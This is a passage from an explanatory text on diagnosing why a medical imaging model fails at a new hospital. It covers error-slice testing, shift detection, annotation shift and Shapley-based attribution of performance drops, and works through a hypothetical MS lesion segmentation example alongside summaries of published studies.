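An error slice found by an algorithm is best treated as a source of hypotheses. Once a team has put a hypothesis into words, it can gather every case that fits the description, including those the model got right, from data that the algorithm never used.

At hospital B, the team might suspect that the model fails more often on blurred scans. It takes 400 new patients and asks someone who can't see the model's results to mark every blurred scan. Suppose 60 are blurred, and the model fails on 15 of them (25%) and on 34 of the other 340 (10%). The difference is 15 points, with a 95% interval from 5 to 28, so the team keeps the hypothesis. If the model had failed on only six of the 60 (also 10%), the team would have dropped the idea and not collected blurred scans for retraining.

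Passing this test makes blur a reliable marker of failure, but not necessarily its cause. Patients who move in the scanner may be sicker, and their illness may cause the failures instead. Experiments on altered images can test whether the model responds to the blur itself.

Gathering the complete group is the expensive part. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, built SemSlicer, a tool that asks a language model whether each item in a dataset fits a description. They estimated that this would cost $0.26 to $9.56 for a dataset of 6,000 comments, compared with $432 for human workers. In tests on 26 known groups, the best version had an average F1 score of 0.76. F1 has the same formula as Dice, applied here to lists of items. The score was much lower for some groups, falling to 0.11 for comments about men.

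Even imperfect groups were often good enough to reveal poor performance. Model performance was significantly worse in seven of the 26 groups, and testing on the tool's version of the groups identified all seven, with one false alarm. All of these tests used text such as online comments and product reviews. A hospital could try the same approach on radiology reports, but a report may not mention blur, tilt or a cable, in which case a person has to look at the images.

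### Clusters in noise and the choice of embedding

A clustering algorithm set to produce 15 clusters will usually produce 15 whether or not the patients fall into groups. Suppose hospital B has 600 patients, the model fails on 15% of them at random, and the algorithm divides them into 15 clusters of 40 by appearance alone. Each cluster would have six failures on average, but there is about a 65% chance that at least one would have ten or more, a failure rate of at least 25%. Domino's clusters can show even higher failure rates by chance, because Domino uses labels and predictions to form them.

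Olesen and colleagues guarded against part of this problem with the gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be if the data had no real clusters. They found that their images do fall into groups, but this doesn't show that the groups are related to the errors. To test that, a team can shuffle the pairs of label and prediction among the images, rerun the whole search, and see how bad the worst cluster looks, repeating this many times. If the worst cluster in the real data is rarely worse than those in the shuffled data, chance is enough to explain it. The search is hopeless on small datasets, since dividing 40 test patients into 15 clusters leaves an average of fewer than three in each.

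The embedding limits what a search can find, since cases can't cluster around a feature that the embedding doesn't represent. Olesen and colleagues, for instance, shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking scans in a similar way could remove most of the visible signs of a new MS lesion 6 mm across.

When Eyuboglu and colleagues searched for planted failures in trained models that classified everyday photographs, precision-at-10 was nearly 15 points lower with the failing model's own embedding than with an outside one. The difference was much smaller for shortcuts, probably because a model that relies on a drain has to represent the drain somewhere. The model's own embedding is therefore a sensible choice for a suspected shortcut, while an outside one is better for a rare kind of patient that the model never learned to distinguish.

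Two outside embeddings can also produce different groups. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a version trained on biomedical images and text, the size of the gaps hardly changed but the groups did. Four of the 15 new clusters were linked to lung disease, while none of the CLIP clusters had been. A cluster of older patients also appeared, and the link with body weight disappeared. The pacemaker cluster turned up both times, which makes it more credible. The cluster of positive predictions also turned up both times, with the same accuracy of 0.61, but that was because both searches used the same predictions.

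## Telling which kind of shift has occurred

Subgroup analysis and slice discovery can show hospital B which patients the model fails on. The team also needs to know what changed between the two hospitals. The easiest check to run is the shift alarm described earlier, which compares scans without using labels.

### Why an alarm is not a diagnosis

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight prediction tasks from outside medicine, using supply-chain records to predict details such as an order's payment terms. The models used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one in a chosen share of cases, here 90%. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020 and tested them on records from after July 2020, during the pandemic. The share of sets that included the right answer fell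 by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 percentage points on another.

Three standard shift tests raised an alarm on all eight tasks, but the rank correlation between the measured shift and the size of the failure was at most 0.19. That estimate is rough because there were only eight tasks. For one of the tests, Lee counted any value above 0.002 as a shift, far below the usual threshold of 0.1. Each task also had at least 88,942 test records, enough to make a trivial difference statistically significant. A busy hospital also collects many scans, so its alarm would have the same weakness.

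The failures correlated much more strongly with how heavily a model relied on its single most important input (a rank correlation of 0.83). In two of the three worst tasks, that input was the sales document number, and the numbers in the test records barely overlapped with those in the training records. The same change did not harm models that relied on more stable inputs.

Lee also tried retraining the models every quarter. On the three worst tasks, coverage rose by 18.9, 15.5 and 2.2 percentage points, the last from a starting point of 0.0%. Even the largest gain was not significant after correction for testing three tasks (p = 0.11), and it came from a single training run. The alarm did not indicate which models were failing, and retraining was not a reliable response to it.

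### Separating prevalence from appearance

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that detects a shift and then classifies it as prevalence shift, covariate shift (a change in the images, whether from scanners or from patients), or both. The method needs a labelled reference set from the source hospital but no labels from the target hospital.

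The first stage detects a shift by comparing images from the two hospitals using two representations. The first is the probability the model gives to each class. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two hospitals' cumulative curves of these probabilities. The second is a set of features from a separate network, trained without labels to summarise everyday photographs. A permutation test measures the distance between the two hospitals' features, then shuffles the images between hospitals many times to see how often chance produces a distance as large. A Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of tests.

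The two representations are sensitive to different shifts. On 1,000 chest X-rays, the feature test detected 65% of prevalence shifts and all the changes in scanner or in the proportion of women. The output test detected more of the prevalence shifts but fewer of the other two kinds, and averaged 60% across all three. Together, the two tests detected nearly all the shifts.

The second stage estimates how common the disease is in the target images. Roschewitz and colleagues use a refined technique for this, but simple algebra shows the principle. In the earlier prevalence example, the MS model had a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90 and flagged 140 of hospital B's 1,000 patients. If p is the prevalence, the flagged share must be 0.90p + 0.10(1 − p), so

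p = (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.05

That is the true prevalence at B, found without a single label. The method then resamples the reference set so that 5% of its patients have lesions, and repeats the comparisons:

| Features after matching | Outputs after matching | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No longer differ | Not needed | Prevalence shift only |
| Still differ | Differed before, but no longer do | Both |
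| Still differ | Still differ, or never did | Covariate shift only |

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays from Spain, mammograms from the United States, and retinal photographs from the United States, India and France. They created shifts by sampling test sets with different proportions of sick patients, women, or images from each scanner or site. With 500 test images, the method correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixed ones. It needed more images to identify subtle shifts.

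These results were obtained under favourable conditions, since the test images came from the same collections as the reference images and only the proportions changed. A hospital with a scanner that nobody at A has used is a harder case. The prevalence estimate also assumes that the model's outputs for sick patients follow the same distribution at both hospitals, and likewise for healthy patients. Suppose B has the same 20% prevalence as A, but its scanner raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 15%. The model flags 30% of patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of 25%. The outputs may well agree after matching to that figure, and the team would then wrongly conclude that prevalence had changed as well as the images.

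Even when the method correctly identifies covariate shift, hospital B can't tell from the result whether the cause is a new scanner or new patients. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding recorded information such as age and scanner type. The method also doesn't show whether the model's performance has fallen.

### Testing each link in a causal graph

A team with labels from both hospitals can test the possible changes one at a time. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) starts with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. It then adds a variable S for the site. An arrow from S to a variable means that variable's distribution differs between sites even among patients who match on all its other direct causes.

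To test for such an arrow, the team has to remove differences that come from the causes. Suppose 20% of patients are over 60 at hospital A and 50% at hospital B, and a progressive form of MS affects 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones at both. The overall rate is 14% at A and 20% at B. Weighting each patient by the inverse of their age group's share at their hospital gives both hospitals an even split between young and old. The rate is then 20% at each, so the graph needs no arrow from site to disease. Because there may be several causes in practice, Schrouff and colleagues train a classifier to predict the site from them and derive the weights from its predictions. They repeat the comparison on many random resamples to obtain a p-value.

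One of their two applications was a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, choosing among 26 common conditions and an "other" category. A prediction counted as accurate if the right answer was among the model's top three. The developers trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on US test cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

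In the graph for this task, age and sex affect both the condition and the image, and the condition affects the image. The tests went through the variables in that order:

1. Age differed between the sites, with a median of 40 in the US and 44 in Colombia. Sex did not.
2. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 categories differed significantly in frequency. For example, women over 65 had more eczema and psoriasis in the US data and more actinic keratosis, a sun-related skin change, in the Colombian data.
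3. Among patients with the same age, sex and condition, the images differed too. One visible sign was the number of photographs per case. For older women with a common benign growth, the median was three in the US and five in Colombia.

All three parts of the data had therefore changed, which explains why equal performance in the US didn't guarantee equal performance in Colombia. Error rates for a given age group and condition are sure to carry over if images of that condition at that age follow the same distribution at both sites, but the third test found that the distributions differed. The analysis doesn't show which of the three changes harmed performance, or by how much.

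Testing for shifts ruled out some easy repairs. In the second application, which predicted long stays in intensive care, the tests again found several changes at once. When Schrouff and colleagues adjusted that model's predictions to treat age groups equally in the source units, the accuracy gap between age groups fell from 7% to 0.8% there but rose to 11.4% in the target units.

The conclusions depend on the assumed graph and on the variables that both sites record. A test that finds no difference is weak evidence that nothing changed. To test the images, for instance, Schrouff and colleagues reduced each case to the output of a model trained on the US data, so they would have missed any difference that didn't affect that output.

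### When the labels changed and the model did not

In the skin example, an arrow from site to condition could mean a condition is more common in Colombia or that dermatologists there label it differently. Annotation shift is the hardest shift to diagnose because the same ambiguity at hospital B makes it unclear whether the model is wrong at all.

In the TU Delft student thesis *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, Ianatchkova (2026) points out that a radiologist applying the same rules may label the same disease differently because it looks different on another hospital's scans. Different labels are therefore not proof of annotation shift.

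The thesis proposes a two-way test. A team trains one model on each hospital's labels and runs both models on both hospitals' images. It then calculates the net direction of the errors, where Ŷ is the prediction and Y the label:

net direction = P(Ŷ > Y) − P(Ŷ < Y)

If hospital B's radiologist ignores small lesions, a model trained at hospital A will mark too much by B's standard, and a model trained at B will mark too little by A's. Ordinary deterioration can lower both models' scores, but it is less likely to push their errors in opposite directions. The team also trains a classifier to tell the two hospitals' images apart. If the classifier can't, a difference between scanners is a less likely explanation.

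Ianatchkova tried this on hip X-rays that experts had graded for osteoarthritis. One set of labels counted grade 2 and above as disease, and the other counted grade 1 and above on the same images. The model trained on the stricter labels had a net direction of 0.12 on those labels and −0.02 on the more inclusive ones. The model trained on the inclusive labels had a net direction of 0.18 on the stricter ones. When Ianatchkova instead blurred the images and reduced their contrast, the classifier distinguished the altered images from the originals perfectly, and the errors did not reverse.

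The pattern on the hip X-rays is in the expected direction but not strong, since the second figure is only 0.06 above the baseline. It also comes from an artificial change of threshold within one dataset. In simulated data, a change in how disease appeared in the inputs produced errors that partly resembled those from annotation shift, even though the labelling rule stayed the same. The test can't detect experts who are merely less consistent, because their errors have no direction. It also requires enough labels from B to train a second model, which is a lot of work for a hospital that doesn't yet know whether it needs a new model.

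A more direct test is to have experts from both hospitals label the same cases. The team takes perhaps 30 scans from each hospital, removes anything that identifies the source, and mixes them. At least two experts from each hospital outline all 60 without seeing the model's outlines or any earlier ones. The team then scores the model against each group of experts. Some invented mean Dice scores show how to read the result:

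| | A's experts | B's experts |
|---|---|---|
| A's scans | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| B's scans | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Changing the experts lowers the score by about 0.15 on either set of scans, while changing the scans lowers it by only 0.03 or 0.04, so most of the gap comes from the labels. The test needs scans from both hospitals because if B's experts had differed from A's only on B's scans, they might have been adapting to their own scanner. Using two experts per hospital helps separate a local convention from one person's habits.

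This test shows that the experts disagree, but not who is right. The model learned from A's experts, so its agreement with them is not evidence that they are right. Ianatchkova notes that stronger evidence would need a proxy for the patient's true condition, such as expert consensus, an independent measurement or the later course of the disease. At hospital B, follow-up scans could show whether the spots its radiologist leaves out behave like MS lesions.

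### Changed patients or a broken pipeline

The data-pipeline faults described earlier can also look like a change in the patients. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate the true values in a population from the values that a data pipeline records. Their running example, which like Lee's is not clinical, is a music streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. If customers listen less, recorded activity falls and cancellations rise. If the software fails to match customers to their listening history and fills in zeros, recorded activity also falls, but customers are no more likely to cancel than before.

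To show why the difference matters, Leest and colleagues used two existing methods to estimate a model's F1 score without current labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to past customers who resemble the current ones, which is appropriate if the population changed. Optimal transport pairs each current record with a past one and borrows its label, which is appropriate if only the recording changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate, along with the error from simply assuming that the score had not changed:

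| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held. When it didn't, the estimate was worse than assuming no change at all.

Leest and colleagues therefore look for evidence in the pipeline's logs, which record whether each step succeeded, how old the data were, and which software version processed them. When their method finds a fault, it reproduces that fault in past labeled data, then reweights those data to resemble the current population, using only the fields that the fault left intact. They run the model on the resulting data to estimate its current performance, and repeat the run without one fault to estimate how much fixing that fault would improve performance. In experiments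 with simulated faults in real datasets, treating pipeline faults and population changes separately generally improved both estimates.

If Hospital B's export software logs which MRI sequence it sent and whether it rescaled the brightness, the team could reproduce export faults in Hospital A's labelled scans. For example, if the logs show that the software skipped rescaling for half of the scans, the team can skip it for half of A's scans and measure how much the Dice score falls. But the team can reproduce only the faults that somebody has identified, so it may still mistake the effect of an unlogged step for a change in the patients.

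### Detecting a fall in performance without labels

Some methods aim to raise an alarm only when a shift worsens the model's performance. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) does this by measuring disagreement between variants of a model. The model's final layer represents a range of plausible settings instead of a single one, and sampling from this range produces many variants, which give slightly different predictions for each patient. The variants mostly agree with the main model on familiar cases but are more likely to disagree with it on unfamiliar ones.

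The method, called D3M, draws many random batches of unlabelled source cases. For each batch, it records the highest rate at which any variant disagrees with the main model. It calculates the same rate at the new hospital and raises an alarm if that rate is higher than, say, 90% of the source rates. It doesn't need the training data after deployment, so a vendor could supply it without sharing patient records.

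D3M raised an alarm in 89% of trials with ten images and 99% with 50 when tested on lymph-node tissue images from different hospitals, where the model was known to do worse. It was much less reliable on heart disease records, raising an alarm in 38% of trials with ten patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and the results varied widely between runs. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a model that predicts death within 14 days of hospital admission. The model's performance hardly changed in the years after its training data ended, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on older ones, D3M detected the drop in performance.

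That makes D3M a better alarm than a test that reacts to any difference, but it doesn't distinguish a blurry scanner from a new type of patient or show which patients the model fails on. The guarantees that Nguyen and colleagues prove also hold only under assumptions about the shift and about how the true labels relate to the inputs.

### Changes that unlabelled data cannot reveal

If the only change at hospital B is a stricter radiologist, a shift alarm won't detect it, and neither will D3M or the method of Roschewitz and colleagues. These methods receive the same kind of images whichever rule the radiologist follows, so more scans would not help.

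The relation between inputs and labels can change even when every label is correct. If a new treatment lets more patients survive, a model that predicts death from admission records will overestimate their risk, even if the records look the same as before. Methods that estimate performance without labels assume that some part of this relation has stayed fixed. That assumption may be reasonable, but it can't be tested with the unlabelled data.

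A small labelled sample can at least show that something is wrong. If patients' Dice scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, outlines for 30 of B's scans would estimate the mean to within about 0.05, enough to detect a fall from 0.80 to 0.62. The team should choose those scans at random, because if it labels scans only after an alarm, it may never label any from a hospital where the images look normal but the labels have changed.

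## Dividing a performance drop among its causes

A team that tests for shifts may find that several things changed at once, as Schrouff and colleagues did with skin photographs from Colombia, but it still won't know how much each change affected performance. The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect in medical images, as it was in Lee's supply-chain records. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports large shifts in the images at two outside sites, but a substantial loss of performance at only one. To measure the effect of one cause, the team has to estimate the score the model would have had if only that cause had changed.

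### Case mix and changed relation

A model can do worse at a new hospital because more of the patients there are hard for it, or because it does worse on the same kind of patient. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) separate these two effects in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. The first corresponds to covariate shift (a changed mix of inputs) and the second to concept shift (a changed relation between input and label).

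The obvious calculation takes hospital A's failure rate for each kind of patient and applies it to hospital B's mix. It breaks down if B has patients of a kind that A never had, because A has no failure rate for them. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the hospitals only on the kinds of patient that both have. If p(x) is how common patients like x are at A, and q(x) how common they are at B, the shared group gives them a weight of

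s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The weight is large only where both hospitals have many such patients, and zero where either has none. Let r_A(A) be the failure rate at A, and r_A(S) the rate at A after the team reweights A's patients to match the shared group. With the same notation for B, the rise in failures has three parts:

r_B(B) − r_A(A) = [r_A(S) − r_A(A)] + [r_B(S) − r_A(S)] + [r_B(B) − r_B(S)]

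In the earlier example, the MS model had a clinically meaningful failure in 4% of patients at A and 15% at B. Suppose the patients fall into three types:

| | Some large lesions | Only small lesions | Earlier brain surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A's patients | 80% | 20% | None |
| Share of B's patients | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Share of the shared group | 67% | 33% | None |
| Failure rate at A | 2% | 12% | Unknown |
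| Failure rate at B | 5% | 15% | 35% |

At A's failure rates, the model would fail on 5.3% of the shared group, 1.3 points more than on A's own patients, because the shared group contains more people with only small lesions. At B's failure rates, it would fail on 8.3% of the same group, so 3.0 points come from a changed relation. The remaining 6.7 points are the difference between that 8.3% and the failure rate for B's actual patients. They come mostly from patients with earlier brain surgery, who were absent from the training data, and partly from small lesions being even more common at B.

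So small lesions contribute to both the first part and the third. Cai and colleagues concede that the line between those two parts can be arbitrary, so it is safer to add them and say that the case mix explains 8.0 of the 11 points.

Real patients don't come sorted into types, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability that a patient came from each hospital. Using equal numbers of patients from each hospital, they weight each of A's patients by the probability of coming from B, and each of B's by the probability of coming from A. In the table, a patient with only small lesions has a two-in-three chance of coming from B, and one with large lesions has a one-in-three chance, so each small-lesion patient at A counts twice as much as each large-lesion patient there. A patient with earlier brain surgery must be from B, and so gets a weight of zero.

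The method works only for scores that are averages over cases, such as the failure rate or the mean Dice score per patient. It does not work for PPV, AUC or an F1 score computed over a whole dataset.

### Tests with a known answer

Cai and colleagues tried the method on census data, with a model that predicts whether someone has a job. In one test, they left education out of the inputs, trained the model on people in West Virginia and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relation between the inputs and employment, 0.8 to the first part and 1.4 to the third, with standard errors of about one point or less. This fits the test's design, because people who match on the remaining inputs but differ in education have different chances of having a job. After they added education and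 retrained on West Virginia data alone, the model reached 70% in Maryland.

In two other tests, the training data had either no people over 25 or too few. With none, the third part correctly accounted for 17.2 points and the others for almost nothing. With too few, the first part accounted for 2.0 points and the third for 5.2. Cai and colleagues recommend collecting new cases if the third part is large and reweighting the existing ones if the first part is. Yet in the second test, where the third part was larger, reweighting alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The split between mix and relation held up in these tests, but the split between the two kinds of mix was a weak guide to whether the model needed new data.

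*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) makes a similar comparison with patients from five hospitals. It develops a model on data from four hospitals, tests it on the fifth, and then tests it again on only those patients who resemble the development data. For one hospital, the model seemed not to transfer in the standard test, but most of the performance drop came from a different mix of patients. For another, more of the drop remained after matching, so the model may be less reliable than its developers' own test suggested.

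### Shapley shares

Cai and colleagues' split would group a new scanner and a new type of patient together as changes in the inputs. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) divide the drop more finely in *Why did the Model Fail?* They start from a causal graph and treat each variable's distribution, given its direct causes, as a mechanism that may have shifted. For the MS model, acquisition and annotation are two such mechanisms.

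The method considers mixtures of the two hospitals, in which some mechanisms work as they do at B and the rest as they do at A. If C is the set of mechanisms taken from B, the mixture has the distribution

P_C(v) = Π P_B(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ) for i in C × Π P_A(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ) for i not in C

where the parents of a variable are its direct causes. Suppose the MS model has a mean Dice score of 0.80 when both mechanisms work as at A, 0.74 with only acquisition shifted, 0.72 with only annotation shifted, and 0.62 with both shifted. The team could introduce the two changes in either order:

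| Order | Due to acquisition | Due to annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition first | 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06 | 0.74 − 0.62 = 0.12 |
| Annotation first | 0.72 − 0.62 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08 |
| Average of the two | 0.08 | 0.10 |

A team that used only the first row would conclude that annotation matters twice as much as acquisition, while one that used only the second would conclude that acquisition matters more. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the gains of a group effort, removes this dependence on order by averaging each cause's contribution over all orders. It assigns 0.08 to acquisition and 0.10 to annotation, which add up to the full drop of 0.18.

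For n mechanisms, let D(C) be the drop in score when only the mechanisms in C have shifted. The share of mechanism i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [D(C ∪ {i}) − D(C)], over all sets C that leave out i

The last bracket is the extra drop from shifting mechanism i when those in C have already shifted. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the mechanisms in C come before i. With two mechanisms, both weights are ½. A mechanism that hasn't changed gets a share of zero, and one whose change helps the model gets a negative share.

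On their own, the two changes lower performance by 0.06 and 0.08, which adds up to 0.14. The remaining 0.04 of the drop appears only when both changes are present, as might happen if B's scanner makes the model draw lesions too small while B's experts draw them generously. The data don't show which change is responsible for that 0.04, so splitting it evenly, as the Shapley value's averaging does, is a convention.

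For the same reason, a cause's share of the drop does not predict how much performance would improve if the team fixed only that cause. If the team undid only the acquisition shift, the annotation shift would remain and Dice would rise from 0.62 to 0.72, a gain of 0.10 rather than the acquisition shift's share of 0.08. Undoing only the annotation shift would raise Dice by 0.12.

### Scores for mixtures that nobody has observed

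Hospital B can measure the 0.80 and the 0.62, but not the 0.74 and 0.72, which are scores for hypothetical hospitals. Zhang and colleagues estimate such scores by applying importance weighting to Hospital A's cases.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of patients are over 60 at A and 50% at B, and the model's mean Dice at A is 0.70 for older patients and 0.825 for younger ones, which averages 0.80. To match B's age mix, each older patient at A gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each younger one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted mean is 0.76, so the change in age alone would lower the mean Dice by about 0.04.

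For a scan, nobody can write down how common it is at each hospital. A classifier can supply the weight instead. In a pool with equal numbers from both hospitals, an older patient has a 71% chance of coming from B, and the odds of 71 to 29 give the same 2.5. If a variable has causes of its own, the method needs two classifiers:

w = [P(B | variable, causes) / P(A | variable, causes)] × [P(A | causes) / P(B | causes)]

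The second ratio removes any difference already present in the causes. For annotation, one classifier takes the scan and its outline as input, and the other takes only the scan. If B's scans look different but its experts follow A's rule, the two ratios cancel and every weight is 1. When several mechanisms shift, the team multiplies their weights.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts death in intensive care, using the American records that Singh and colleagues had studied. They trained it on patients in the Midwest and used only 250 patients from the South, to imitate a hospital with few labels. The model's Brier score was 0.0366 higher (worse) in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that (29.5%) to age. The researchers had removed some of the older patients from the training data, so the method found a shift they knew was there, but the correct share for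 age was unknown.

Retraining with additional older patients from the Midwest shrank the performance gap by 36.6%. The new model also did better in the South than one trained on the two datasets merged or one trained on the few southern patients alone. This is some evidence that the attribution identified a useful repair.

### Scanner or annotator in MS lesions

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published study to the running example. It extends the Shapley approach to segmentation and covers two mechanisms, acquisition and annotation. The study used nnU-Net models and MRI scans of 53 people with MS from four centres, with outlines by seven annotators.

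In the first experiment, they trained a model on one annotator's outlines and tested it against each of the others. In the second, they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth. They measured the drop in Dice and in an F1 score, which they presumably computed over whole lesions, since over voxels it would equal Dice. The table gives the mean attribution and its standard deviation, in points out of 100:

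| What changed | Metric | Due to acquisition | Due to annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Dice | 1.6 ± 7.1 | 7.4 ± 8.9 |
| Annotator | F1 | 5.8 ± 12.3 | 12.8 ± 14.8 |
| Centre | Dice | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 2.6 ± 5.8 |
| Centre | F1 | 14.2 ± 12.9 | 8.4 ± 9.8 |

On average, the mechanism the researchers set out to change received the larger share of the performance drop in both experiments and on both metrics. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited.

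Every standard deviation in the Dice rows is larger than its mean. If the ± describes the spread between pairs of annotators, and the spread is roughly bell-shaped, then about one pair in five would have a negative annotation share even though the annotator had changed. Some attributions in the annotator experiment reached 52.6 points. An average over many pairs may still be informative, but hospital B is only one pair.

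The experiments also didn't isolate the shifts. When only the annotator was supposed to change, 1.6 points of Dice and 5.8 of F1 were still attributed to acquisition. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have outlined different sets of patients, or that their habits drifted over time, and say real datasets always contain some such confounding. If all seven annotators had outlined the same scans, the acquisition share should have been zero, and those points would be estimation error.

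In the centre experiment, the centres may also have had different patients as well as different scanners. A method with only two mechanisms has to attribute the effect of smaller lesions or milder disease to one or both of them. The weights may also mix the causes, because the formula in the paper leaves out the second ratio, which removes differences already present in the scans. Unless the software includes that ratio, part of the drop caused by the change in the scans would be counted in the annotation share.

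The main limitation is that no one has measured how much of the drop in these data comes from the scanner, so the attributions can't be checked. Gordaliza and colleagues call for synthetic experiments in which the true shares are known. Until someone runs them, the study shows that the calculation is possible for 3D outlines and gives plausible averages, but it falls far short of showing that a hospital could rely on the method.

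### Attributing the drop to recorded variables

A hospital usually wants a more specific answer than "acquisition". *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2021) uses Shapley values to divide the drop among recorded factors such as age, sex and X-ray view. The method needs no causal graph. It resamples the outside hospital's cases to match the home hospital's distribution of one factor after another, records how much the AUC recovers at each step, and averages each factor's contribution over random orderings of the factors.

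The method was tested on models that detect pneumothorax, trained at the NIH, Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The NIH model's AUC fell by 0.147 in Boston. X-ray view accounted for 0.053 of the drop, other diseases in the same image for 0.028, and age, sex and image size together for 0.007, which left 0.059 unexplained. This was the method's best result. Across all six pairs of hospitals, the recorded factors explained 27% of the drop on average, and almost none of it between Stanford and Boston.

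The unexplained remainder in a result like that is useful because it shows the team that the listed causes don't account for the whole drop. In the approach of Zhang and colleagues, the shares always add up to the whole drop. If the real cause is missing from the graph, the method attributes its effect to the listed mechanisms, and the team can't see the error in the output.

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for tables of patient data. The method first divides the performance drop into three parts, due to shifts in baseline variables such as age, in the other inputs given those variables, and in the outcome given all the inputs. It then assesses individual variables within the last two parts. For each set of variables, it calculates how accuracy would have changed in different groups of patients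 if only those variables had shifted, and compares this with the actual changes. It scores the match with a measure similar to R², the share of variation that a statistical model explains, and uses the Shapley formula to convert the scores for sets into a value for each variable.

Feng and colleagues applied this decomposition to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% on general patients and 53% on those with heart failure, and most of the drop came from a change in the inputs. A simple comparison of averages flagged nearly every variable as different, but the decomposition singled out two diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this believable because more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance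 use.

The method also gives confidence intervals, which the other Shapley methods described here lack. Even with 3,750 patients in each group, the intervals were too wide to tell which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

### If the causal graph is wrong

Zhang and colleagues assume that the team knows the causal graph and has recorded every variable in it. In their small example, the same drop is attributed entirely to whichever of the input and outcome causes the other. In general, a team can't tell from the data alone which one is the cause. In a simulation where only the relation between input and outcome had changed, using the correct graph gave the input a share of zero, but using the reversed graph gave shares to both mechanisms.

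For medical images, the causal graph can reasonably run in either direction, because disease changes how a scan looks and an expert labels the scan by looking at it. Suppose MS is rarer at hospital B and nothing else has changed. A graph that runs from disease to scan attributes any drop in performance to prevalence, while one that runs from scan to label divides the drop between a change in the scans and a change in the relation between scan and label, because prevalence affects both. Zhang and colleagues used the second kind of graph for lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, where pathologists label the images. They attributed most of the drop in accuracy to the images, but their graph could not identify a change in how common tumours are as a separate cause.

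The requirement to record every variable is even harder to meet, because records rarely capture everything about a patient that affects a scan. Zhang and colleagues reply that a wrong graph may still give a reasonable attribution, though a less concise one. That may be true if the graph splits one cause between two mechanisms. But a wrong graph could also lead a hospital to replace its scanner when the drop was due to differences in the patients.

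Wu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues use methods that don't need a full graph, but Feng's team still has to decide which variables count as baseline and assume that the shifted variables come before the rest.

### If the hospitals barely overlap

Importance weighting requires that A has at least some cases like those at B. This is often true when comparing a handful of recorded variables, but it may never be true for images. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospitals from chest X-rays was almost never wrong. A classifier that good gives nearly all of A's scans a weight close to zero, which leaves almost no cases in the shared group that Cai and colleagues use. They note that their decomposition is invalid if the two sites have no cases in common.

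A less extreme case can be more dangerous, because the calculation still returns a number. Suppose 98 of A's 100 scans get a weight of 0.1, and the two that look like B's get a weight of 45. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 2.5, so the estimated score for the mixture depends almost entirely on those two scans. A team should calculate the effective sample size before interpreting any of the shares.

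Gordaliza and colleagues make the classifier less confident by penalizing abrupt changes in its output and averaging over altered copies of each scan. This makes the weights less extreme, but it can't supply scans that A never took.

The other reply is to describe each image by a short list of features from a neural network, as Cai and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do. Images that differ pixel by pixel may have similar features, so the overlap improves, but the attribution then depends on the features. Cai and colleagues compared two models that classify land use from satellite images, using each model's own features. One of them, DANN, was trained to make the features of older and newer images hard to tell apart.

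| Part of the drop in accuracy | Standard model | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cases harder than the training average | 2.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Changed relation | 0.0 points | 5.3 points |
| Cases rare in training | 4.6 points | 1.5 points |

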